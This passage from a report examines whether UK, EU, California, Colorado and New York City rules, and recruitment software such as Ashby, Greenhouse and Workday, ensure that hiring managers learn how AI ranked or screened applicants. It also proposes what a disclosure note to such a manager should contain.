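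None of this guidance is final. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026) says the consultation closes on 29 May, and another law firm, Edwin Coe, expected the final version later in the year. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which was still to come as of 9 November, according to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

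The older recruitment draft suggests that employers train staff not to give AI recommendations undue weight, and that they record each time a reviewer overrides an automated decision. Both suggestions would help approving managers, if the ICO keeps them. A manager who saw the record of overrides would know how often the recruiter had found the software wrong.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

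The UK rules developed from Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which still applies in its original form across the EU. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an employer relies on the contract or consent exception, an applicant can still contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a person to intervene.

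In a December 2023 case about credit scores, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for employers to avoid Article 22 just by adding human approval at the end of a process.

A bank refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions.

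The judges held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in people's protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Applicants would have to seek an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

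Hiring has a similar gap. A rejected applicant for a payroll job might ask the manager why they weren't shortlisted, but the manager never saw their application. The recruiter knows that the applicant ranked 180th, but perhaps only the vendor knows why.

The judgment makes it difficult for an employer to defend a ranking by pointing to the manager's approval. If nobody reads past the 25th CV, the employer relies entirely on the ranking for everyone below that point. The outcome is less clear if a recruiter reads every CV but nearly always agrees with the software. The judges set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and their case involved a score passed between two companies, whereas an employer often runs the ranking software itself.

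The judgment also doesn't require anyone to tell the manager that AI ranked the candidates. The bank knew it had received a score, whereas a manager who approves three finalists may depend just as heavily on a ranking without knowing it exists. The judges had no reason to consider that situation.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, came closer to it in 2026. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports that a company planned to use AI to analyse CVs and to score and rank applicants. Like the municipality's vendor, the company called the software a support tool and promised that a person would always make the final decision. The AEPD still issued a formal warning and required the decision-maker to be able to assess the AI's score critically and reach an independent conclusion.

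An employer who follows this advice must at least tell the decision-maker about the score, because nobody can critically assess a score they don't know about. But the AEPD was addressing a single company that had not yet introduced the tool. It issued a preventive warning, not a penalty, and did not need to be certain that the company would break the law.

A new Spanish decree, in force since 5 October 2026, also requires employers to tell most employees in writing if they use algorithmic or automated decision systems. A hiring manager is usually an employee, so they might learn from this notice that their company uses such software. But the notice concerns their own employment and wouldn't tell them that software had ranked the applicants for a particular vacancy.

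More enforcement is likely. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. Breaching Article 22 can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to automated decisions under the article.

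### The EU AI Act and the named overseer

Unlike the GDPR, the EU AI Act regulates the design and use of AI systems themselves. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk and places detailed duties on both the provider and the deployer. These duties were due to apply to recruitment from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Three articles determine what an employer's staff will learn about a tool. Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It must also supply instructions with details including the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The provider can meet this duty by sending the instructions to HR.

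Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, defined as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". This applies particularly to systems that give information or recommendations to people who make decisions, such as ranking tools.

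Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

The approving manager benefits from this only if the employer names them as an overseer. The payroll company could instead name the recruiter, train her to recognise automation bias and give her the power to change the ranking. She would then know a great deal about the software, but Article 26 does not expressly require her to share any of it with the manager.

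Other parts of the Act require employers to inform people, but they don't fill this gap either. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on those workers, but this doesn't cover the payroll manager, who uses the system's results and isn't subject to it. The employer must also tell applicants that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them. Under Article 86, some people affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the AI's role in it. A rejected applicant could therefore learn more about how the shortlist was made than the manager who approved it.

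The Act can arguably be read more broadly. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and an overseer who sees only one stage may not be able to prevent harm at a later one. Suppose the recruiter warns HR in October that the parser misreads career breaks, but the manager chooses a finalist in November without hearing about it. The oversight has then failed when the search could still have been reopened. A regulator might conclude that the employer should have informed the manager or named them as a second overseer.

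This is a reasonable interpretation, but regulators and courts have not tested it, and they can't apply these duties to recruitment tools before December 2027. The wording of Article 26 favours the narrower reading because it refers to the people the deployer assigns, not to everyone who relies on the output.

Some of the AI in the payroll example might also fall outside the high-risk category. The Act exempts certain systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, as long as they don't profile people. A vendor could try to claim this exemption for software that condenses interview transcripts, but would have a much weaker case for a ranking tool, since scoring people on their suitability for a job is profiling.

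### California: knowing how to use the output

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision-making technology that cover hiring by larger businesses, which have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

The regulator defines human involvement more precisely than UK or EU legislation does. A human decision-maker must "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision". They must also analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on their analysis.

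The same person must meet all three conditions. An employer can't meet them by pairing a recruiter who understands the scores but has no authority with a manager who has authority but doesn't know about the scores. If only the manager can decide who gets an interview, the manager has to see the ranking and know how to use it. Otherwise, the employer must treat the tool as one that makes decisions.

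This is the strongest indirect reason for upward disclosure in any of these rules, but it depends on how the employer divides the work. The payroll recruiter decides whom to interview without asking the manager, so she could be the human decision-maker for the 25 applicants whose CVs she reads. Nobody analyses the other 235 applications, so the company would have to comply with the rules on automated decisions, which include notice to applicants but not to the manager.

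California also has a law from September 2026 on firing workers based on AI decisions alone. It covers current workers, so it doesn't help a manager approving a new hire.

### Colorado: a well-informed reviewer, after the decision

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains the most detailed description of what a reviewer of an AI-assisted decision needs to know. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers hiring, lending, housing and other areas. The governor signed it on 14 May, weeks before a stricter 2024 law was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It replaces that law's duties of care and risk assessments with a system based mainly on notices (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

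The act applies when software "materially influences" an important decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by narrowing the options. Unlike in the UK and California, an employer can't avoid the act by having a person review the output. A ranking that determines which 25 CVs a recruiter reads would almost certainly count as material influence, even if she reads them carefully.

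An applicant who loses out can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the available primary evidence, have training in how to conduct the review and not "default to the system output". They also need access to enough information to understand:

- what the output is for, and its material limitations
- what categories of information went into it
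- the principal factors that produced it.

For the payroll ranking, the primary evidence would presumably be the applicant's CV rather than the software's score or summary. The reviewer would also have to learn that the score measured how closely a CV matched the job description, and that the certificate was a requirement. The vendor can withhold its source code and other trade secrets, but must give the employer a statement of the tool's known limitations and instructions for human review where these apply.

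This would be close to ideal for an approving manager, but it comes too late. Applicants can request a review only after an adverse decision, and the employer has to offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose the applicant ranked 26th asks for a review in March, and the company assigns it to the payroll manager. The manager then learns how the ranking worked, but only after the new analyst started in February. If the company assigns the review to an HR director instead, the manager may never find out.

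Applicants receive more information than managers here, too. An employer must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must also give the applicant a plain-language description of the technology's role.

To write that description, someone at the payroll company has to work out what the software did. The company would owe the description to at least the 235 people whose CVs nobody read. If it prepared the description before the manager chose a finalist, it could send the manager a copy with almost no extra work. The act doesn't require this, but the company couldn't say that finding out what the software did would be too much work, because it would already have to do so for the applicants.

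The act is less clear about drafts and summaries. It excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, draft or organise information for certain kinds of human review. It also excludes systems that only summarise information for a person and don't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The half-page interview summaries probably fall within these exclusions. The AI-written paragraphs recommending the three finalists are harder to classify, because the recruiter chose them herself but the software supplied the reasons.

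Colorado's act requires the state attorney general to adopt rules on the notices and human review by 1 January 2027, and allows further rules on what "materially influence" means. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and employers will often get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins. Litigation could still affect how or when the act applies. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes that a federal lawsuit preceded the decision to replace the 2024 law.

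Under the act, using automated technology does not excuse an employer's violation of discrimination law, whatever the attorney general decides. A court must divide fault between the employer and the developer based on how much each was at fault. The act doesn't set out how to divide responsibility inside the employer among HR, the recruiter and the manager.

### New York City: how much weight the score carries

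New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and at least ten business days' notice to candidates who live in the city. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making.

The city's rules give that phrase a narrow meaning. An employer must do at least one of three things:

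- rely solely on the tool's score, classification or ranking
- give that output more weight than any other criterion
- use it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

The law can therefore cover a piece of software at one company but not at another. It wouldn't apply if a recruiter scored every applicant for experience, qualifications and a written answer, and gave each of these 30% of the total and the AI score 10%. It would apply if she used the AI score alone to decide which CVs to read, even if a manager later interviewed the finalists at length.

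The AI score may affect the total by more than its formal weight of 10%. Someone who sees it first might adjust the other three scores to match it, just as pathology experts moved their estimates towards an AI's.

The employer also has to know how its staff use the output to work out whether the law applies. A manager who has never heard of the score can't report how much it affected the shortlist, so the employer has to ask the recruiter or check the system's records. The law doesn't require the employer to tell the manager what it finds.

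The status of summaries is also unclear. The city's rules exclude software that only translates or transcribes existing material, such as a recorded interview, but they don't mention software that condenses it. The law could cover a summary that ends with a recommendation, but probably not one that only shortens the transcript.

### Complying without telling the manager

An employer that hired in all these places could follow every rule and still not tell the manager that AI was involved. It could notify applicants, train the recruiter as the overseer, let her make the screening decisions and have an HR director review complaints, while the manager received three AI-drafted recommendations under the recruiter's name.

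The table compares what each set of rules requires. "Reviewer" means whoever carries out the human review or oversight, who may not be the approving manager.

| Rules | Who must receive notice | What the reviewer must know | Does anyone have to tell the approving manager? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D (since 5 February 2026) | Applicants subject to solely automated decisions | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, under draft guidance | Only if the employer relies on the manager for human involvement |
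| EU GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | Applicants subject to solely automated decisions | Not listed in the article; Spain's AEPD expects a critical assessment of the score | Only if the manager is the reviewer |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 (for recruitment, from 2 December 2027) | Applicants, and workers on whom the employer uses the system | The system's capacities and limitations, and the risk of automation bias | Only if the employer names the manager as an overseer, on the narrower reading |
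| California privacy rules (compliance by 1 January 2027) | Applicants, if the tool replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | How to interpret and use the output | Only if the employer relies on the manager as the human decision-maker |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Applicants, before use and after an adverse decision | Intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors | Only if the manager conducts a review that an applicant has requested |
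| New York City Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | Candidates who live in the city | Not specified | No |

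## What a disclosure to the hiring manager contains

The law rarely requires anyone to tell hiring managers about AI, so what they learn depends mostly on the recruitment software and the recruiter who sends the shortlist. Software makers publish guides to what each user can see, but these guides contain the makers' own claims, and an employer's settings can change much of what they describe.

### What recruiters and managers see

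In the recruitment system Ashby, staff write criteria for a vacancy or accept ones that AI suggests from the job posting. According to Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review*, the software marks whether each applicant meets each criterion, or returns "undecided", and users can click the result to see the reason. They can also sort applicants by the percentage of criteria met, filter the list and act on a whole group at once. Human reviewers' ratings go into a separate average, which stays empty until someone scores the applicant. In Ashby's announcement of the feature, *Manage inbound application volume with AI-Assisted Application Review*, Ramirez adds that reviewers see citations beside the AI's output and can override it.

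Hiring managers see all this only if the employer gives them enough access. An older permissions guide from Ashby describes a basic tier for people who only submit interview feedback and referrals. People in this tier can read a candidate's CV before an interview but can't open the candidate's profile, where the AI evaluations appear, or the list of applicants.

Ashby also lets employers hide the AI's evaluation of any applicant who hasn't seen a notice about automated processing. Its guide to the feature doesn't describe an equivalent check that the hiring manager has seen one.

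Greenhouse, another recruitment system, has a feature called Talent Matching that compares CVs with criteria and weights chosen by the hiring team. Greenhouse's support pages list five results: strong, good, partial or limited match, and "needs manual review". Within each group, the software orders people by application date, so the first name under "strong match" isn't necessarily the strongest candidate. Users can see which skills matched, but only site administrators, and job administrators with the right permission, can view match scores. Greenhouse also records which criteria were active when a candidate received a result.

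Greenhouse's descriptions of Talent Matching could confuse a recruiter who wants to be open. *Building trust through transparency* states that the software "does not score, reject or advance candidates automatically", while the support pages refer repeatedly to a "match score". Greenhouse may mean only that the software takes no action by itself, but a recruiter who had read the first description could tell a manager in good faith that it scored nobody.

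A manager also can't tell whether AI shaped a shortlist just by knowing which products the company has bought. Greenhouse lets employers switch the AI off for a single job, so AI may have shaped one of a recruiter's shortlists but not another.

Workday's HiredScore software grades candidates for recruiters, according to Workday's *HiredScore AI for Talent* (2026). Managers have their own dashboard. Workday's *Hiring Manager Dashboard* explains that recruiters email managers when candidates are ready, and managers then open the candidates' profiles and give feedback to progress or reject them. After a decision, the software moves the applicant to a read-only section where the manager can view the entire hiring process for the role, so some managers may see this information too late to use it in their decision.

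Employers can hide identifying details from managers, a feature that Workday's *HiredScore AI for Recruiting* presents as a way to make hiring fairer. Hiding them may reduce a manager's bias when comparing people on the shortlist, but it doesn't help the manager find out who was left off.

Other products differ in how much they show hiring managers. According to Hireology's *AI Match*, a job's assigned hiring managers can view the AI's results. Hirevue's *Reviewing Interviews for Hiring Managers* describes managers reviewing the specific candidates that recruiters share with them. Managers at the University of Missouri System, a group of American public universities, likewise see the candidates a recruiter has shared in the recruitment product Phenom, according to the system's *Phenom Hiring Manager Application*. UKG's *Hiring Manager Permissions* explains that employers can show managers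 either every applicant from the start or only those who pass an initial review.

Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide* asks customers to decide which users can view results, when staff may override a match score and how to document an override. So a manager who can't see the rejected pool may be blocked only by a setting that HR could change in a few minutes. Employers could give every approving manager access to the results for their own vacancy.

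### What AI developers require

Some recruitment products run on language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose usage policies restrict what customers may build. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review.

Anthropic's September 2025 policy treated hiring tools and CV screening as high-risk uses. A qualified professional had to review the output before anyone acted on it, and people who received the output directly had to be told that AI had helped produce it. Anthropic said these requirements applied to consumer-facing uses rather than dealings between businesses, so they may not have covered a ranking that only a recruiter saw.

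Both policies protected applicants by requiring a human reviewer, but neither set out what that reviewer must know about the model's part in the decision. As in most of the laws on AI in hiring, the recruiter could be the reviewer and the manager could hear nothing. (Developers revise these policies often, so employers should check the current versions.)

### What a manager can check in a yes, a score or a rubric

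Seeing the software's output helps a manager only if it contains something to check. A list of requirements with a finding for each gives them much more to check than a bare "shortlist".

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested how well language models perform with different output formats. For each of 14 jobs, they created a synthetic CV with every required qualification. They then made variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, giving 210 CVs in total. Four models judged each CV 20 times. Because the researchers knew what they had changed, they could tell whether a judgement moved in the right direction.

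Scores from 0 to 100 were the most sensitive to changes in three qualifications, and yes-or-no answers were the least. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the CV lost three required qualifications. The same model still shortlisted that CV every time when asked for a yes or no. A manager who saw only the "yes" would have had no sign that anything was missing.

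But scores from different models don't mean the same thing. The researchers found that the cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73. A candidate with a score of 65 would therefore be above the cut-off for one model and below it for another.

A rubric marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear, and a manager can check any entry against the CV. The entries can be wrong. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, the models' detection rates ranged from 26% to 87%, although all four models reliably noticed added preferred qualifications. A manager with little time should probably start by checking the essential requirements marked "present".

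The table applies these findings to a manager's review.

| Output | What the manager can check | What the manager still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether they agree, after reading the whole CV | Which requirement decided the result, and how close it was |
| Score from 0 to 100 | How far the candidate is from the cut-off, if they know it | Which qualifications raised or lowered the score |
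| Rubric | Each finding against the CV | How much each finding counted, unless the employer states the weights |

In comparisons of two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. If software ranked a shortlist by comparing candidates with each other, the manager should know that, and whether anyone repeated the comparisons with the candidates in a different order.

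Roy and colleagues also argue that records should separate evidence from exceptions. Suppose HR waives the certificate for a strong payroll applicant. The record should show "absent, requirement waived by HR", not "present". The applicant makes the shortlist either way, but the manager can see that someone made an exception only if the record is accurate. No recruiters or managers took part in the study, so it's still unknown whether such records would help them catch more mistakes.

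### What to log and whom to name

Sharma and Molamohammadi propose that employers log which AI tools evaluated each application and at what stage. They also want a record of the system version behind each screening decision, the settings and thresholds applied, and any manual override. Vendors would log their own updates.

A fictional example shows why an employer needs a dated log of model versions. The employer's vendor buys the company that made its matching model, and the version in use no longer matches the original fairness documents. A recruiter later notices that the software is filtering out certain groups at unusually high rates, but nobody can tell whether this started before or after the takeover. With the log, the employer could compare rejections from the two periods and find the applicants to reconsider.

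A log of software activity doesn't show who was responsible for the settings. Zhao and Wei propose a deployment record that would. For each stage of hiring, it names who owns the requirement, who can change a score or filter, and who approves an outside action such as a rejection email. It would also cover how candidates can contest their data and what happens when sources disagree. In the payroll vacancy, the record would have had to name an owner for the certificate requirement, and that person might have asked where it came from.

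Some products already keep parts of such a record. Ashby's *Manage Access Roles* describes a history that shows what changed in each access role, when it changed and who changed it.

Names also matter because two people can each assume the other has checked. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring case with two official overseers. A recruiter and a manager could easily make the same assumption, so a disclosure should state what the recruiter did not check.

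Automatic records are safer than memory for most of this information. A recruiter who handles 20 vacancies at once may forget where she set a threshold, and she may prefer not to mention how much the software did. A log records the threshold for every applicant as the software applies it.

Logs miss any AI used outside the recruitment system, such as when a recruiter pastes a CV into ChatGPT. They can also make a quick glance look like a careful review. Ramirez reports that Ashby's vice president of talent used the company's AI feature to review 1,500 applications in six hours, or about 14 seconds each. Grouping similar applications may well speed up reading, but a manager who saw only "reviewed by a person" might assume a much more thorough review.

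The best disclosure would therefore combine both sources. Software would fill in the counts, versions and thresholds, and the recruiter would add what she checked, what she changed and which other tools she used. Both pairs of researchers acknowledge that nobody has validated their proposals in practice.

### A note for the 200-applicant vacancy

In the invented vacancy for a senior post, 200 people applied, 50 failed the hard requirements and 15 reached the shortlist. Suppose the recruiter used AI scoring to help choose the 15 and now sends the shortlist to the manager. The following note was written for this report, and the tool and details in it are fictional.

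> **Senior planning officer: how we got from 200 applicants to 15**
>
> ChatRank 4.2 excluded 50 people who failed the yes-or-no requirements, which you set. It interviewed the other 150 by chat, then scored and ranked them. AI drafted the interview questions and their weights, and I approved them without changes. I read the interviews of the top 30 and of another 30 chosen at random, and shortlisted 12 from the first group and 3 from the second. Nobody read the other 90 interviews or the 50 excluded applications. You can see these 140 people by opening the vacancy, choosing "All applicants" and filtering by "Not read". ChatRank tends to score short answers too low, and the vendor has not tested it on senior jobs. Until rejections go out on Friday at noon, you can add anyone to the shortlist or ask me to read more.

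The manager can use the opening lines to ask whether every yes-or-no requirement was essential. If the vendor later announces a fault in version 4.2, HR can find the vacancies it affected.

The lines about criteria show which choices were the manager's and which were the AI's. The words "without changes" give the manager a reason to check the interview questions for any that don't belong.

The random sample shows how many good candidates the ranking may have missed. Three of those 30 people, or 10%, deserved a place on the shortlist. At that rate, the 90 unread interviews would include about nine more. The sample is small, so the true number could be as low as one or above 20. Reading all 90 at five minutes each would take seven and a half hours, and the manager can use the estimate to decide whether the post justifies that time.

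The figure of 140 keeps the manager from believing, or telling a director, that a person considered every applicant. Knowing the weakness, the manager could do a quick check by opening a few unread interviews with short answers rather than picking them at random. The instructions at the end and the Friday deadline let the manager act on what they find, provided HR has given them access to the full list.

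A bare "AI-assisted" label wouldn't help the manager make any of these checks. It would have applied to all three ways the municipality considered installing its tool. It would also apply to trivial uses such as spelling correction, which the note leaves out because they wouldn't change what a careful manager checks.

The note also leaves out the candidates' scores, so that the manager can grade a few people first and open the scores afterwards.

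### Timing and routine approval

This note should arrive with the shortlist, while the manager can still reopen the search. Some of its contents would be more useful earlier. If the payroll manager had known before the advert went out that AI had added a certificate requirement, they could have deleted the requirement in seconds. Once 140 people have received rejections, correcting the mistake means apologising to them and asking whether they still want the job.

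Machine-written interview summaries come later, so they need their own short disclosure before the manager chooses a finalist. The disclosure should link each important claim in a summary to the transcript and state whether the recruiter compared the two.

The example is about 150 words long and takes less than a minute to read. A longer note could add how the vendor trained its model, but HR can keep general facts like that on file. The note should mostly cover the vacancy at hand, so that managers don't learn to skip it, as judges may skip cautions that are the same in every case.

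A manager can end up clicking through even a good note without reading it, and a ticked box marked "I have read this" doesn't prove otherwise. Zhao and Wei don't count passive approval as meaningful oversight, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

One remedy would be for the system to have the manager grade two unread interviews, chosen at random, before the shortlist can be approved. That would take about ten minutes. Two interviews can't establish whether the ranking is sound, but grading them would make the manager look at some of the people the ranking left out. HR could also compare these grades with the software's scores across many vacancies to learn how often the two disagree.

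Employers could test whether the note is worth the effort. Zhao and Wei suggest comparing their own, more detailed handover with ordinary review while giving reviewers the same amount of time. Employers could similarly give some managers the note and others only an "AI-assisted" label, with 30 minutes per shortlist for both groups. The note would be useful if the managers who received it found more wrongly excluded applicants without discarding more good finalists.

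AI may soon draft such notes. Ashby lets administrators share an AI agent across a company, for example to give every hiring manager the same debrief format. The agent has only the permissions of the person using it, so it can't show managers applicants they aren't allowed to see. HR Tech Feed's *Greenhouse Launches New AI Capabilities* describes a Greenhouse agent, expected in the third quarter of 2026, that would give hiring managers briefings and answer questions about candidates with links to sources. If software like this writes the disclosure, the numbers should come directly from the log, and the note should be labeled as drafted by AI.
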